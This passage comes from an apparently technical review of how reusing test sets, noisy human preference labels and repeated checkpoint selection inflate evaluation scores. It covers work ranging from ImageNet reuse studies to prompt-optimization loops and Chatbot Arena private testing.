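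where z is about 1.7 for a single comparison at 95% confidence and grows as the number of comparisons rises. The left side is 30 and the right side is about 12, so B passes easily. It would still pass as one of 4,545 comparisons, provided the developers had planned them all in advance. By contrast, after only 50 experiments the margin around A's own error rate grows to half a percentage point either way, too wide to separate it from B's. A reused test set can therefore go on ranking models correctly long after its absolute scores have become unreliable.

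Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) developed a related idea into a bound on overfitting in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Choosing among classifiers can inflate the test score only if they fail on different items. If a thousand classifiers all failed on exactly the same items, any test set would overstate or understate their accuracy by the same amount, and choosing among them could not inflate the score further.

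The similarity of two models is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity over all 2,145 pairs was 0.85. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have averaged 0.62. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

For two equally accurate models with similarity s, the difference between their scores on n items has a standard deviation of √((1 − s)/n). On 50,000 images, this is 0.17 points at a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.28 points at 0.62, the similarity expected if errors were independent. The higher similarity therefore reduces the noise that could make one model look better than the other by about 40%.

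The standard union bound does not account for similarity between models. Mania and colleagues count the full chance of a misleading score for only one model. For each other model, they add only the chance that its score is badly inflated while the first model's is not. This rarely happens when the models are similar, so the total is much smaller than the standard bound.

For 50,000 test images and models with 75.6% accuracy, the standard method guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models' scores will all be within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models multiplies that number by about four. It rises to around 100 million under the stronger assumption that every model gets a certain share of easy images right and that errors on the remaining images are independent. Real ImageNet models do not quite fit this assumption because they also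 share errors on the harder images, but the researchers expect that extra similarity to help.

Similarity between models also helps with adaptive reuse. If all the models a developer might have built fall into relatively few groups of near-copies, the bound can depend on the number of groups instead of the number of models. Under a suitable condition on the number of groups, the possible error after k rounds grows with the fourth root of k instead of its square root, about the same improvement as adding noise provides. The condition is hard to check because it also covers models that nobody has built.

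The similarities that the researchers could measure were still high. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with random settings and saved ten checkpoints from each, and the checkpoints agreed much more than they would by chance. They also ran an automated search that used earlier results to propose new network designs. Its 20 highest-scoring designs averaged 96.9% accuracy and 97.6% similarity, whereas independent errors would give a similarity of about 94%.

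This explanation fits the many runs in which Fregonara and colleagues found no gap, because the same settings tended to perform best on both sets. Its scope is less clear. Mania and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left open why the models are so similar and whether models for other tasks are similar too.

### Does the reassurance hold for language models?

Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, which may include the benchmarks themselves. If a model has trained on the test items, they are no longer a holdout. This is training-data contamination. It differs from reuse, in which the developers have seen scores on the items but the model has not trained on them. Both problems can make scores drop when the model is tested on fresh items, so a drop does not identify the cause.

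*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, the closest equivalent to a new ImageNet test set. It contains 1,205 arithmetic problems commissioned to match GSM8K, a public set that OpenAI released in 2021. When annotators saw one new problem among four old ones, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved about the same number of problems from each set in 15 minutes, and two models from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both. Coverage error was therefore probably small.

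Accuracy fell by as much as eight points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little change. On 1,205 problems, an accuracy of 80–90% has a standard deviation of about one point from chance alone, so the largest drops are clearly too large to be due to chance.

Contamination appears to explain some of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, though the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had used a reward model to train it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct solutions even if the policy was never trained on the problems. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although they assigned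 a high probability to the text and their training data was known to contain a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suggest that some developers may also have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chosen their final checkpoints by benchmark score. Of these explanations, only choosing checkpoints by benchmark score reuses the holdout, and the researchers did not estimate how much it contributed.

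Newer results show larger drops but don't separate the causes any better. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, although Kimi stayed ahead. The changed tasks may be harder, so these figures are weaker evidence of overfitting than the GSM1k results.

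The same paper has direct evidence of contamination. When the researchers let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continue writing after answering a question, it reproduced other test items that were not in its prompt. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the items along with their reference solutions. Marking every reproduced item wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is too harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those items anyway, but it shows how contamination can change a ranking when some models have seen much more of a test than others.

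Modern leaderboards also report more than a single accuracy figure for each model. Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the protection Blum and Hardt described. With separate scores for mathematics, coding and safety, many more models can set a record under some weighting of the scores, and each record gives developers feedback. In the worst case, once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the number of test items needed for reliable results after k submissions rises from the order of log k to the order of √k.

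Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote method. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the resulting system took first place on the reused items but not on held-out items in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the attacker also saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten or matched on all tasks, the figure was 95%. The attacks were deliberate and used more than 32,000 submissions on three of the four benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

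### The conditions behind the evidence

The reassuring results come from settings with several features in common, and reward training may lack any of them:

- The test sets were large, usually with 10,000 items or more. In the comparison of models A and B above, the same error rates on 500 items would not give a significant result even for a single comparison.
- The candidates were similar. They mostly failed on the same items, so choosing between them exploited little luck.
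- The search was weak. Developers tried a limited number of models and probably reacted mainly to clear gains, and the one controlled experiment used 30 random trials. No algorithm was adjusting a model millions of times to raise the score.
- The score came from the true labels. A classifier could raise its accuracy only by matching more of them, so there was no judge error to exploit.
- The source of the items was fixed. Every model faced the same images with the same labels, and a new model did not change what the next test should contain. When Recht and colleagues varied only how they selected images, accuracy moved by 14 points.
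- Researchers cared more about rankings than levels. The best MNIST model kept its place although its error rate on new digits was a third higher than on the old ones. That hardly matters for choosing between models, but it could matter a great deal to a team deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

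## Small, noisy sets of pairwise human judgements

Sets of human preferences are usually much smaller than the classification benchmarks that remained reliable despite reuse, and their labellers often disagree. Each label also has only two options, which makes the set easier to exploit.

### How many judgements developers collect

Human checks on trained policies can be tiny. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, one of the researchers compared images for 30 prompts, judging each comparison once. The blinded check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* covered 150 pairs, and the researchers did not present it as a statistically powered evaluation.

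Checks on judges are somewhat larger. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models against human choices in four domains, after excluding ties. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared language-model verdicts with stored human labels on a subset of three preference test sets. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark of answers to legal questions. *PRMB* (2026) is a benchmark of counselling dialogues, and humans audited part of it. *TaP* (2025) generates preference data automatically, and humans checked a random sample.

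| Set | Items | Standard error for a judge that is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* | 30 | 8.4 points |
| *DualEval*, by domain | 120–376 | 4.2–2.4 points |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | 150 | 3.7 points |
| *PRMB*, human audit | 200 | 3.2 points |
| *TaP*, human check | 300 | 2.6 points |
| *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
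| *LegalRewardBench* | 1,331 | 1.3 points |
| ImageNet validation set, for comparison | 50,000 | 0.2 points |

Recent agreement rates are a little higher than the roughly 73% among InstructGPT's labellers in 2022, though the tasks differ. Human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of the *TaP* sample and about 80% of the legal pairs. The legal figure comes from a double-blind check of only 5% of the benchmark, or about 67 pairs, so its standard error is about five points. In the counselling audit, three licensed therapists matched the benchmark's labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs. That task may have been easier because each pair compared a counsellor's original reply with one written by a model.

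Larger collections exist, but mostly for other purposes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 annotators, mainly to train judges. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely, so it does not show how often two annotators agreed before this filtering.

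Other large benchmarks for judges partly test correctness instead of human preference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark with 18,593 prompts, compared with 2,985 in the earlier RewardBench, but only some of it tests preference. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose correctness for their 1,865 prompts because preferences are subjective. Their overall score weights six domains equally, and scores in the smaller domains are noisy. The leading judge scored 66.3% on the 160 prompts that test following precise instructions, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

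### What 500 pairs can resolve

A holdout of 500 pairs is fairly typical of these sets. A judge's accuracy of 70% on that many pairs has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 0.19 points for a classifier's accuracy of 75% on 50,000 images. The 95% intervals are therefore about ±4 points for the judge and ±0.4 points for the classifier.

Developers can remove much of the noise by comparing judges on the same pairs, which helps a great deal when the lead is large. On 195 coding pairs in *DualEval*, a proprietary reward model scored 73.9% and a public one 57.3%, a net lead of about 32 pairs. That lead would be significant under the test Yadav and Bottou used for digit classifiers, however often the two models disagreed.

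In the miscellaneous domain, the models scored 71.5% and 65.5% on 200 pairs, so the better one got 12 more pairs right. This difference would pass the same test only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 50 pairs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 87.

Comparing candidates on the same items helps image classifiers just as much, so 500 items still leave ten times as much chance error as 50,000 if the candidates disagree equally often. The disadvantage could be larger in practice, since Mania and colleagues measured high similarity among image classifiers, and candidates in reward training may be less alike.

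### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Suppose annotators pick the wrong output in a random quarter of pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of cases. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs matches the label in 65% of cases. The annotators' errors shrink the difference between the judges from ten points to five, and even a perfect judge would match only 75% of the labels.

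Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, give the general formula. If each label is right with probability q, then

expected measured difference = (2q − 1) × true difference

The right label here is the one that most of the annotator population would choose. Wrong labels leave the chance error in the comparison about the same, because it depends on how often the judges disagree with each other. But they weaken the signal, which halves when only 75% of labels are right (q = 0.75). Since chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the developer then needs about four times as many pairs as with error-free labels.

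Agreement rates give a rough estimate of q. If two annotators are each right with probability q, independently, they are both right or both wrong with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², which is their agreement rate. Then (2q − 1)² = 2a − 1, so the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(2a − 1). This factor is 1.7 at 80% agreement and 2.2 at InstructGPT's 73%. One wrong label in four corresponds to 62.5% agreement, which is lower than most published rates.

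The table shows how many pairs a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level, when two judges disagree on 10% of pairs.

| Wrong labels | Agreement between two annotators | Lead of 5 points | Lead of 2 points | Lead of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 | 1,500 | 6,200 |
| 11% | 80% | 410 | 2,600 | 10,000 |
| 16% | 73% | 540 | 3,400 | 13,000 |
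| 25% | 62.5% | 990 | 6,200 | 25,000 |

With 500 pairs and ordinary levels of agreement, a developer can reliably detect a lead of about five points but often misses smaller ones. A judge that appears to be one or two points ahead may well be worse.

Label noise also increases reuse error indirectly. Random label errors push all the measured scores closer together, and Russo and Zou showed that selection depends more on luck when candidates are nearly tied. The limit on inflation for a fixed list of candidates stays the same, but the winner's curse can bring inflation closer to it.

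Noisy labels can still produce the right ranking if there are enough of them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from a noisy web crawl by matching images to the text around them. Popular image classifiers ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. This is consistent with the formula, in which noise shrinks every difference by the same factor and so leaves the order unchanged. But ImageNot is as large as ImageNet, so even the reduced differences could be distinguished from chance.

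### Why two options give the least protection

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, offer another reason for ImageNet's durability. Random guesses are right about half the time with two options but only once in a thousand with 1,000 classes, and their scores vary much less, so there is less luck to exploit. On 50,000 items, the score of a random list of answers has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points with two options and 0.014 with 1,000.

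Their upper bound covers any method that starts with no knowledge of the labels and asks for k accuracy scores on n items with m classes. With high probability, its best score exceeds the guessing rate of 1/m by no more than the order of

max( √(k·ln n / (n·m)), k·ln n / n )

The proof takes a union bound over every possible sequence of scores, as in the earlier calculation for adaptive choice. The number of classes matters because unusually good matches with random labels are rarer when there are more classes.

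Ignoring logarithms, the first term is larger only while k is below roughly n/m. Above that, the bound no longer depends on m, and the attacker needs about one query for each extra item. For ImageNet, n/m is only 50, so the upper bound alone overstates how much 1,000 classes protect a heavily used test set.

The researchers' attack gives a better idea of the practical difficulty. Like Blum and Hardt's majority vote, it combines random lists of labels, but it gives more weight to higher-scoring lists. The inflation is at least of order √k / (m√n). In simulations with 100,000 items, the number of queries needed for a given inflation grew slightly faster than the number of classes.

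Feldman and colleagues then attacked ImageNet itself, starting from the predictions of a model that was 75.1% accurate. After 5,200 queries, the results were as follows:

| What the attack used | Gain on the reused images |
|---|---|
| The model's probabilities for all classes | 0.42 points |
| Only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident | 1.44 points |
| Those images, with only the model's two most likely labels for each | 3.0 points |

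The attack was effective on ImageNet only after the benchmark was turned into a smaller test with two options per item. A preference holdout is already small and already has two options per item. With 500 pairs, an attacker could also learn every label in about 500 queries by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose or fell. On ImageNet, 5,200 queries would be enough to try just one alternative label on about a tenth of the images.

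Giving the judge more options would help. Malik and colleagues ask for the one correct answer among four, mainly to lower the guessing rate from 50% to 25%. By the formulas above, going from two options to four reduces the upper bound by about 30% when the first term applies, and halves the inflation that the attack guarantees.

This advantage mostly concerns deliberate attacks, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned practitioner would carry one out by accident. If a developer picks the best of several trained models, the noise in each score depends only on the model's accuracy and the number of items, not on the number of classes. A binary judge and a 1,000-class classifier that are both 75% accurate have equally noisy scores on the same number of items. The large tuning gaps that Fregonara and colleagues found on MRPC, a two-option text task, may be due more to its small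 size than to its number of options.

### New pairs or repeat labels

A developer who can afford more labels has to choose between labelling new pairs and asking more people about the same ones. Many benchmark designers collect several labels per item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is better for comparing two binary classifiers when the budget is large enough.

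Suppose the budget is 1,500 labels, each correct with probability 0.75. The better judge has a true lead of two points, and the judges disagree on 10% of pairs.

- With one label on each of 1,500 pairs, the measured lead averages one point. The better judge comes out ahead about 89% of the time.
- With three labels on each of 500 pairs, the majority is right 84% of the time and the measured lead averages about 1.4 points. The better judge comes out ahead only about 83% of the time, because the set has a third as many pairs.

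The general argument is similar. Taking the majority of three labels per item increases the measured difference by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces chance error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. This comparison relies on a loose bound, so the full proof uses a sharper result about rare events. The theorem applies only to sufficiently large samples, but a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller sizes.

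The result seems to conflict with an experiment by Nie and colleagues, in which three annotators judged each pair. When the researchers tested one type of judge on one randomly chosen label per pair, training barely changed its score (from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%). On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same judges improved from 66.8% to about 71%. The researchers concluded that measuring progress requires evaluation with several labels per pair.

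But the unanimous set uses more labels, because it needs three for every pair and throws many pairs away. Suppose a developer has 900 labels, each right with probability 0.75. Training improves a judge by four points on unanimous pairs and not at all on the others, and the old and new judges disagree on 20% of pairs. Three labels per pair would yield about 131 unanimous pairs, and the four-point gain on them would be about 1.0 standard errors. One label on each of 900 pairs would show a gain of only 1.75 points, but that is 1.2 standard errors, so the smaller gain would be slightly easier to detect.

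Repeat labels are still useful for audits. Dorner and Hardt make an exception when the aim is to estimate accuracy precisely, because random errors pull a measured score towards 50% however many pairs there are. If people prefer a policy's output 60% of the time but a quarter of the labels are wrong, the measured human win rate is 55%. A judge that correctly reported 60% would then appear to be off by five points. Labelling part of the sample several times lets the developer estimate the error rate and correct for it. Repeat labels can also help when new items are expensive or when label errors favour the worse candidate.

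Wrong labels are a separate problem in training, because a model can learn them. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to MNIST and found that relabelling old training examples became more important relative to adding new ones as the noise increased. Nie and colleagues found little difference between judges trained on unanimous labels and judges trained on single labels. Neither result directly shows how to build a holdout.

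### Errors that more labels cannot remove

The calculations so far treat wrong labels as random. But annotators may share a bias, such as a taste for longer answers, and choose the longer answer even when a careful reader would consider it worse. Such errors don't average out, and they raise the score of any judge with the same bias.

Suppose judge A alone is right on 8% of pairs and judge B alone is right on 5%, so A has a true lead of three points. Annotators share B's taste for length, and their labels are right on only 40% of the pairs that A alone gets right, but on 90% of the pairs that B alone gets right. The expected measured lead for A is

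(2 × 0.4 − 1) × 8 − (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 5 = −5.6 points

B, the worse judge, appears 5.6 points better. More pairs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Taking the majority of three labels per pair would increase B's false lead to about 7.1 points, because voting makes the final label more likely to match the answer most annotators prefer.

Agreement rates do not reveal this problem, since annotators with the same bias agree with one another. Wang and colleagues found that one supplier's annotators gave strong verdicts more often than another's. They suspect that the suppliers trained their annotators differently, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. Labels from language models are cheaper and more consistent (in *TaP*, the models' labels matched one another on more than 90% of pairs), but they can share biases too. Wang and colleagues note that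 GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses.

To reduce the influence of superficial features, Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs according to differences in length and emoji count. They also compared how often such features appeared in preferred and rejected responses. Filtering changes which pairs enter the data, so it can help when adding more pairs of the same kind would not.

Annotator bias would remain on fresh pairs from the same source, so it is not reuse error. It counts as coverage error if the ratings that matter come from people with different tastes. Image labels can be biased too, but people usually disagree less about whether a photograph shows a dog than they might about which of two condolence letters is kinder.

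### A difference of degree

Small holdouts and random label noise make reuse more dangerous, but a developer can calculate the added danger and offset it. At 73–80% agreement, a holdout would need roughly 83,000 to 109,000 preference pairs with one label each to match the resolution of 50,000 perfectly labelled images. Wang and colleagues kept three labels on each of 40,476 pairs, or about 121,000 labels, so a holdout of that size is expensive but possible. The two-option format also increases the danger only by degree, because adding items reduces the inflation an attacker can achieve, as adding options does.

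A team can use 500 pairs to reject a judge that is much worse than its rival, but the same pairs are a poor basis for choosing among twenty judges within two points of one another. Buying enough pairs would solve that problem only if the labelled outputs still resembled the ones the judge has to score.

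## Choosing repeatedly among checkpoints and versions

Developers usually use a holdout more than once. They score the policy on it every few steps, keep the checkpoint that does best, change the training recipe and run again, so the same few hundred items may guide dozens of decisions.

### How one recipe chose its checkpoints

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe has eight training stages, each starting from a checkpoint of the stage before. Chang and colleagues chose those checkpoints in different ways. In the supervised stage, they tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on five benchmarks. The scores levelled off early, and the team chose step 3,799 from the plateau rather than searching for the highest score. In the instruction-following stage, they ran 90 steps and kept the last one. In the coding stage, they chose step 33, where the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems,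 peaked at 75.9%.

The coding stage is the most exposed to the winner's curse, because the checkpoint was chosen for its peak score and that same score was reported as the result, a gain of 7.3 points. The next LiveCodeBench score in the paper is lower, at 71.2%, but by then the model had been through another training stage and the test conditions may have changed, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the peak was luck.

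In the last stage, the team shipped iteration 29. The paper marks it on the curve of judge scores, which has a point every five steps, but gives no rule for choosing it. In the search stage, evaluations also came every five steps, starting at step 4. If the last stage followed the same schedule, iteration 29 was the sixth evaluation, so the team may have picked it from the curve, but it could equally have stopped there for some other reason.

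The curve and the final win rates both used prompts from Arena-Hard v2. If the curve guided the choice of checkpoint, any luck in those prompts could have carried over into the final results. The reported gains are 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing, and the larger one is probably too big to come mainly from choosing among a few similar checkpoints.

Chang and colleagues also consulted their evaluations more often than the number of checkpoints in the final run suggests. They had already tried prompts from other preference datasets and rejected them, partly because scores for scientific reasoning and instruction following fell. Their recipe shows how many choices a training project makes, but because it involved no new human labels, it doesn't show how much those choices inflate scores on a human-labelled holdout.

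### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that people like equally well. For each one, developers collect 500 human comparisons with the same baseline, and the true win rate is 50%. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 2.24 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected inflation = 1.87 × 2.24 = 4.2 points

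The winner appears to beat the baseline 54.2% of the time, although it is no better than the other 19.

The errors are usually not independent, because the checkpoints answer the same prompts and resemble one another. As with similar image classifiers, only the luck peculiar to each checkpoint causes inflation. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, this part makes up 1 − ρ of the variance, and

expected inflation = 1.87 × 2.24 × √(1 − ρ)

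At a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is 1.3 points, about what a developer would get from choosing between two independent checkpoints.

| Correlation between errors | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.99 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

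Saving checkpoints more often therefore adds little inflation. Going from 20 checkpoints to 100 raises it by about a third, and the increase would be smaller still because neighbouring checkpoints would be more alike.

However, a correlation of 0.9 is probably too high when people do the scoring, because each checkpoint's outputs need new labels, which add new noise. Suppose two checkpoints write the same response to every prompt, but different people compare them with the baseline. If two people agree on 73–80% of comparisons, as in the studies of labellers described earlier, the errors in the two scores have a correlation of only 0.46–0.60. Choosing among 20 identical checkpoints would then inflate the best score by 2.6–3.1 points.

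This problem does not arise when developers compare judges on stored preference pairs. Two judges that give the same answer on a pair are scored against the same label, so a wrong label affects them equally. Testing 20 checkpoints thus counts as fewer than 20 independent queries, but when humans score the outputs, the scores are more independent than the outputs themselves.

Inflation is also smaller when some checkpoints are truly better than others. Suppose their true win rates vary with a standard deviation of two points. If the errors are independent, picking the highest score raises the true win rate by 2.5 points over a random pick, and the winner's score is inflated by 3.1 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the true gain is 3.5 points and the inflation is only 0.4. Picking the checkpoint with the highest true win rate would gain 3.7 points.

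### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

These calculations treat the checkpoints as a fixed list, but developers use one version's score to design the next. Hu and Tang (2026) provide the closest controlled measurement of that process in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their loops edit prompts and do not train a reward model or a policy. All the scoring is automatic, with no human judgements of quality.

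Each loop starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In most runs, the same small Qwen model both follows the instruction and tries to improve it. Each generation has four steps:

1. The model sees the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and writes four new versions.
2. The loop scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items.
3. If the best new version beats the current one on those items, it becomes the current instruction.
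4. The loop repeats with the same selection set, for 20 generations in total.

Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items that they had not used for selection. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main experiment and ran each condition eight times. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the scoring.

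The table shows how far the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy, and how much held-out accuracy had really improved.

| Model and task | Excess with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Real gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 points | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 points |
| Larger model, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 points | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 points |
| Smaller model, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 points | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 points |
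| Smaller model, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 points | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 points |

The excess fell from 13–20 points with 16 items to 1–5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's selection score rose steadily, by 12.5 points in all, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

These figures are well below the theoretical limit. For a fixed list of 80 candidates, the number a full run tries, the limit on inflation is 37 points with 16 items and 9 with 256. If the excess kept shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, it would be roughly 1–3.5 points with 500. That is similar to the estimates for 20 checkpoints, but only an extrapolation. Rewritten instructions can change a model's answers abruptly, whereas neighbouring checkpoints tend to differ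 less, but human labels would add noise that automatic scoring avoids.

Most of the inflation came early. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten, adjusted for how easy the selection items were for the starting instruction. Later generations added less partly because, after the first generation, only 4–39% of rewrites raised held-out accuracy, depending on the model and task.

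Reusing the same items may also slow the damage that reuse causes, because once a lucky instruction is in place, a new version has to beat its inflated score on those items. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". It could block some real improvements, but it also blocks many harmful changes. In a small exploratory test on TREC, they drew 64 new selection items in every generation. These loops replaced their instruction twice as often as loops that reused items, and their real gain was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. The test had only three runs per condition, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. The result is still a reason to doubt that drawing new items at every step would always lead to a better model.

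The overstatement was especially misleading when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model and an instruction that already worked well. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. A training run near its best checkpoint is in a similar position, since most further changes help little.

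The same problem appeared in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. When it started from a strong prompt and chose prompts by their scores on 16 validation items, it reported a 25-point improvement on both tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A larger validation set made the reported improvements far more accurate without clearly producing better prompts. For the same number of evaluations, the smaller set let GEPA try about ten times as many prompts, which may have made up for the noisier choices.

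### Stricter rules and fresh items

As a possible remedy, Hu and Tang tried three rules for replacing an instruction only when the evidence was strong. The first required a statistically significant win at the 5% level on the items where the two versions differed. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best version on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third used results from earlier runs to estimate how likely a change was to help.

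None of them beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. With 16 items, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower on average and the rule based on earlier runs 2.1 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test did much worse on TREC, where it reduced the real gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. It accepted two changes in eight runs of the smaller model, while the simple rule accepted 22. With so few items, even a large real improvement often fails to reach significance.

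The significance test did make the scores less inflated. For the smaller model on TREC, it cut the excess from 17.3 points to 5.9. The practical version of the Ladder has the same trade-off.

The rules worked better on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 such items, the simple rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the rule based on earlier runs raised it by 0.28. A developer therefore can't assume a rule that improves one comparison will improve a long series of them on the same holdout.

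Hu and Tang recommend keeping the selection rule separate from the final report. They scored the starting and current instructions on items the loop had never used. With 64 items, this took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. This separate scoring removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

| Items in the selection set | Average bias of the loop's own report | Typical error of the loop's own report | Typical error with 64 fresh items |
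|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 64 | +6.1 points | 9.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 256 | +1.8 points | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and chance variation. With 256 selection items, the loop's biased report was usually closer to the truth than the unbiased estimate from 64 fresh items. A team that already has several hundred comparisons would need a similar number of fresh ones to get a better estimate. The fresh items stop being fresh once the team uses their scores to choose the next version.

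### Correcting the score after a search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate correction called SIREN. They designed it for searches over prompts and programs, but it could also apply to checkpoints. They argue that a developer who will repeat the search needs to estimate how well the candidates it selects perform on new data, on average, rather than the score of the candidate that won one search.

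SIREN starts after the search has ended, when developers freeze a shortlist of candidates and collect a pool of items that the search never used. They split the pool at random into two parts, use one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and calculate the weighted average score on the other. They repeat this over many splits and average the results. Each split uses different items for weighting and scoring, so a candidate's luck on the weighting items doesn't inflate the result.

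SIREN also calculates a confidence interval, which accounts for the fact that a single item can affect the result through both the scores and the weights. An ordinary interval around the winner's score assumes the developer chose the winner in advance. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the winner's score could overstate its performance and change the decision about which system to deploy.

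In SIREN's main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), where the score lies between 0 and 1. If one checkpoint wins 55% of comparisons and another 50%, their weights are 51% and 49%. The result is close to the plain average of the two, while a team would deploy only the better one. Zhang and colleagues note that the candidate the search returns may have a different expected score from their weighted choice. A temperature setting can concentrate the weights on the highest-scoring candidate, but their proof covers a rule that always picks the highest score only if that rule meets extra conditions.

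Using human labels also costs much more. Scoring 20 shortlisted checkpoints on 500 new prompts would take 10,000 comparisons. If the team only wants to know how good its chosen checkpoint is, 500 fresh comparisons for that checkpoint would give an unbiased estimate.

### Private versions on a leaderboard of human votes

Companies also choose among versions of a model using public votes. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few providers test many versions privately and publish only the ones they wanted. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

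This is the winner's curse with human labels, and the bias tends to be larger than for checkpoints tested on a shared set of prompts. Different users judge each version on different prompts, so the errors in the measured win rates are mostly independent. If 27 equally good versions each got 3,000 votes, ignoring ties, the best measured win rate would be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. With three versions, the average excess would be about 0.8 points.

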